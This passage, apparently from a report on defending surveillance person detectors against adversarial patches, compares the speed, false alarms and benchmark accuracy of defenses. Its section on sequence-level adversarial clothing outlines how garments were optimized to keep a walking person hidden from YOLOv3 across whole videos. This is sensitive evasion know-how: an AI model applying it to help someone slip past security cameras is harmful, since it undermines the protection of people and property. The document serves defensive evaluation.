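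These times are for images of 416 by 416 pixels. PeopleNet's input images have three times as many pixels, so PatchBlock would probably take more than four seconds to process one on an Orin Nano.

PatchBlock used 15.83 joules per batch, compared with 48.87 for Jedi. If a batch contains two to four images, as in the timing tests, PatchBlock uses about 4 to 8 joules per image. Processing one image per second would require 4 to 8 watts, and 30 images per second would require 120 to 240 watts, far too much for a small camera computer.

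PatchBlock is more realistic for a camera that checks a frame every second or two. A person crossing a 10-meter scene at walking pace is visible for about seven seconds, long enough for an Orin Nano to check five small images.

### Rechecking recordings

Slower defenses are usable on recorded footage if they don't have to process every frame. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-center GPU, so a day of video from one camera at 30 frames per second would take 9.6 days. Sampling one frame per second would reduce that to 7.7 hours, and a motion filter that removed nine-tenths of the sampled frames would reduce it to 46 minutes. APEX, the defense by Wang and colleagues, takes 7 seconds per frame and would need about 17 hours for the remaining frames.

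Checking recorded video can't stop an intruder, but it can help investigators find one if the original was kept. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues) includes defended images in which find-and-erase methods removed people's faces along with the patches. The detector still found the people, so its score barely changed, but nobody could have identified them. An operator should therefore run the defense on a copy and store the unedited video.

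### Many frames of the same person

Thys and colleagues estimated how many of a surveillance system's alarms their patch would prevent, treating each photograph as a separate case. On video, an intruder has to stay hidden across many frames, because a single detection may be enough to alert a guard.

Having many frames in which to detect a person helps less than it might seem, because misses in different frames are not independent. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed a shirt, trousers and hat to hide a walking person throughout a video. During optimization, they gave the most weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, so that the pattern would work throughout the video. In 200 clips of people wearing the printed clothes, YOLOv3 missed the person in an average of 86.2%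 of frames. If those misses were independent, it would miss the person in all 30 frames of a one-second clip only about 1% of the time, but it never found the person in 39.6% of the clips.

Optimizing the attack on single frames instead of whole sequences made it much less consistent. The detector still missed the person in 71.3% of frames, but it missed them throughout only 4.2% of clips. Turning around may not expose the wearer, since the camouflage clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles.

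Adversarial clothing is also difficult for defenses built to find a compact patch. Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses on videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, using 192 frames for each kind. The table gives AP in percent for Faster R-CNN.

| Defense | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| NAPGuard | 12.96 | 4.62 |
| SAC | 60.80 | 5.94 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 |
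| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| Spectral decomposition | 85.94 | 18.95 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 99.01 | 100.00 |

NAPGuard, which had a very low break-even share of attacked frames in the benchmark, gives almost no protection against the adversarial clothes. The adversarially trained detector does best and doesn't reduce the number of cameras a computer can handle. But the clothes were designed to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN. In the PBCAT tests, patterns optimized against a detector retrained the same way lowered its AP to between 30% and 40%. This training also lowers clean AP on COCO considerably.

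### False alarms per day

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 2,592,000 frames a day. If a defense raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, it raises about 2,600 false alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds.

The system could wait for several consecutive alarms before notifying a guard. If errors in different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, and would occur about once a year. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a patterned coat that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another 33 ms later.

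Suppose the overall rate stays at 0.1%, but each false alarm continues into the next frame with probability c. The expected number of daily runs that last at least k frames is then

2,592 · (1 − c) · cᵏ⁻¹.

| Chance of continuing into the next frame | All runs per day | At least 3 frames | At least 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 2,589 | 0.003 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 259 | 210 | 12 |
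| 99% | 26 | 25 | 19 |

When errors persist, grouping consecutive alarms into one incident helps a lot, but also requiring three alarms in a row helps little more. Even if the system waited for a full second of continuous alarms before reporting, a guard would get 12 to 19 false reports per camera per day in these examples.

A long waiting period can also make a defense miss real attacks. If a defense detected a patch in 95% of frames and its misses were independent, it would detect the patch in 30 consecutive frames only 21% of the time. Requiring alarms in most of the frames within a second would better tolerate occasional misses.

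False alarms matter less if they only trigger a repair. Mu makes this argument for ADAV, whose second stage may find nothing suspicious and leave the frame unchanged. This uses some processing time, but nobody has to look at the image.

### Measured rates and field trials

Most published false alarm rates are much higher than 0.1%. *Jujutsu* (2021) describes a defense that copies the suspicious part of an image into two other images and raises an alarm if the classifier gives both of them the original image's label. Its false alarm rate on clean images averaged 3.3% across four datasets, which would mean about 85,500 flagged frames a day at 30 frames per second. The rate was higher on datasets of objects, because the copied part sometimes contained a whole object, such as a small bird.

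Jing and colleagues counted how often find-and-erase defenses masked substantial areas outside the patch. In tests with a flower-shaped patch, this happened in 99.65% of images for NutNet, 87.50% for PAD, 14.58% for Jedi and 5.90% for SAC. Jedi and SAC made fewer such errors but found only about 5% of the patches. All of these images contained patches, so the figures don't measure the false alarm rate on ordinary footage.

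Tests on unrelated photographs also can't measure how long a false alarm lasts. The defense in *Fight Fire with Fire* adds a test object to the image and raises an alarm if the detector fails to recognize it. The paper includes a patch-free photograph whose complex background caused a false alarm this way. A fixed camera facing such a background could repeat the error for hours.

There appears to be no published field trial or deployment of a patch defense on a working surveillance network from 2025 or 2026, and no false alarm rate measured over days of ordinary footage. The closest evidence comes from staged recordings, such as those by Wang and colleagues, who filmed printed patches with a handheld camera and extracted 20 frames per second. An operator could get more useful figures by running a defense silently on a few fixed cameras for a week and recording the number and duration of false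 alarms.
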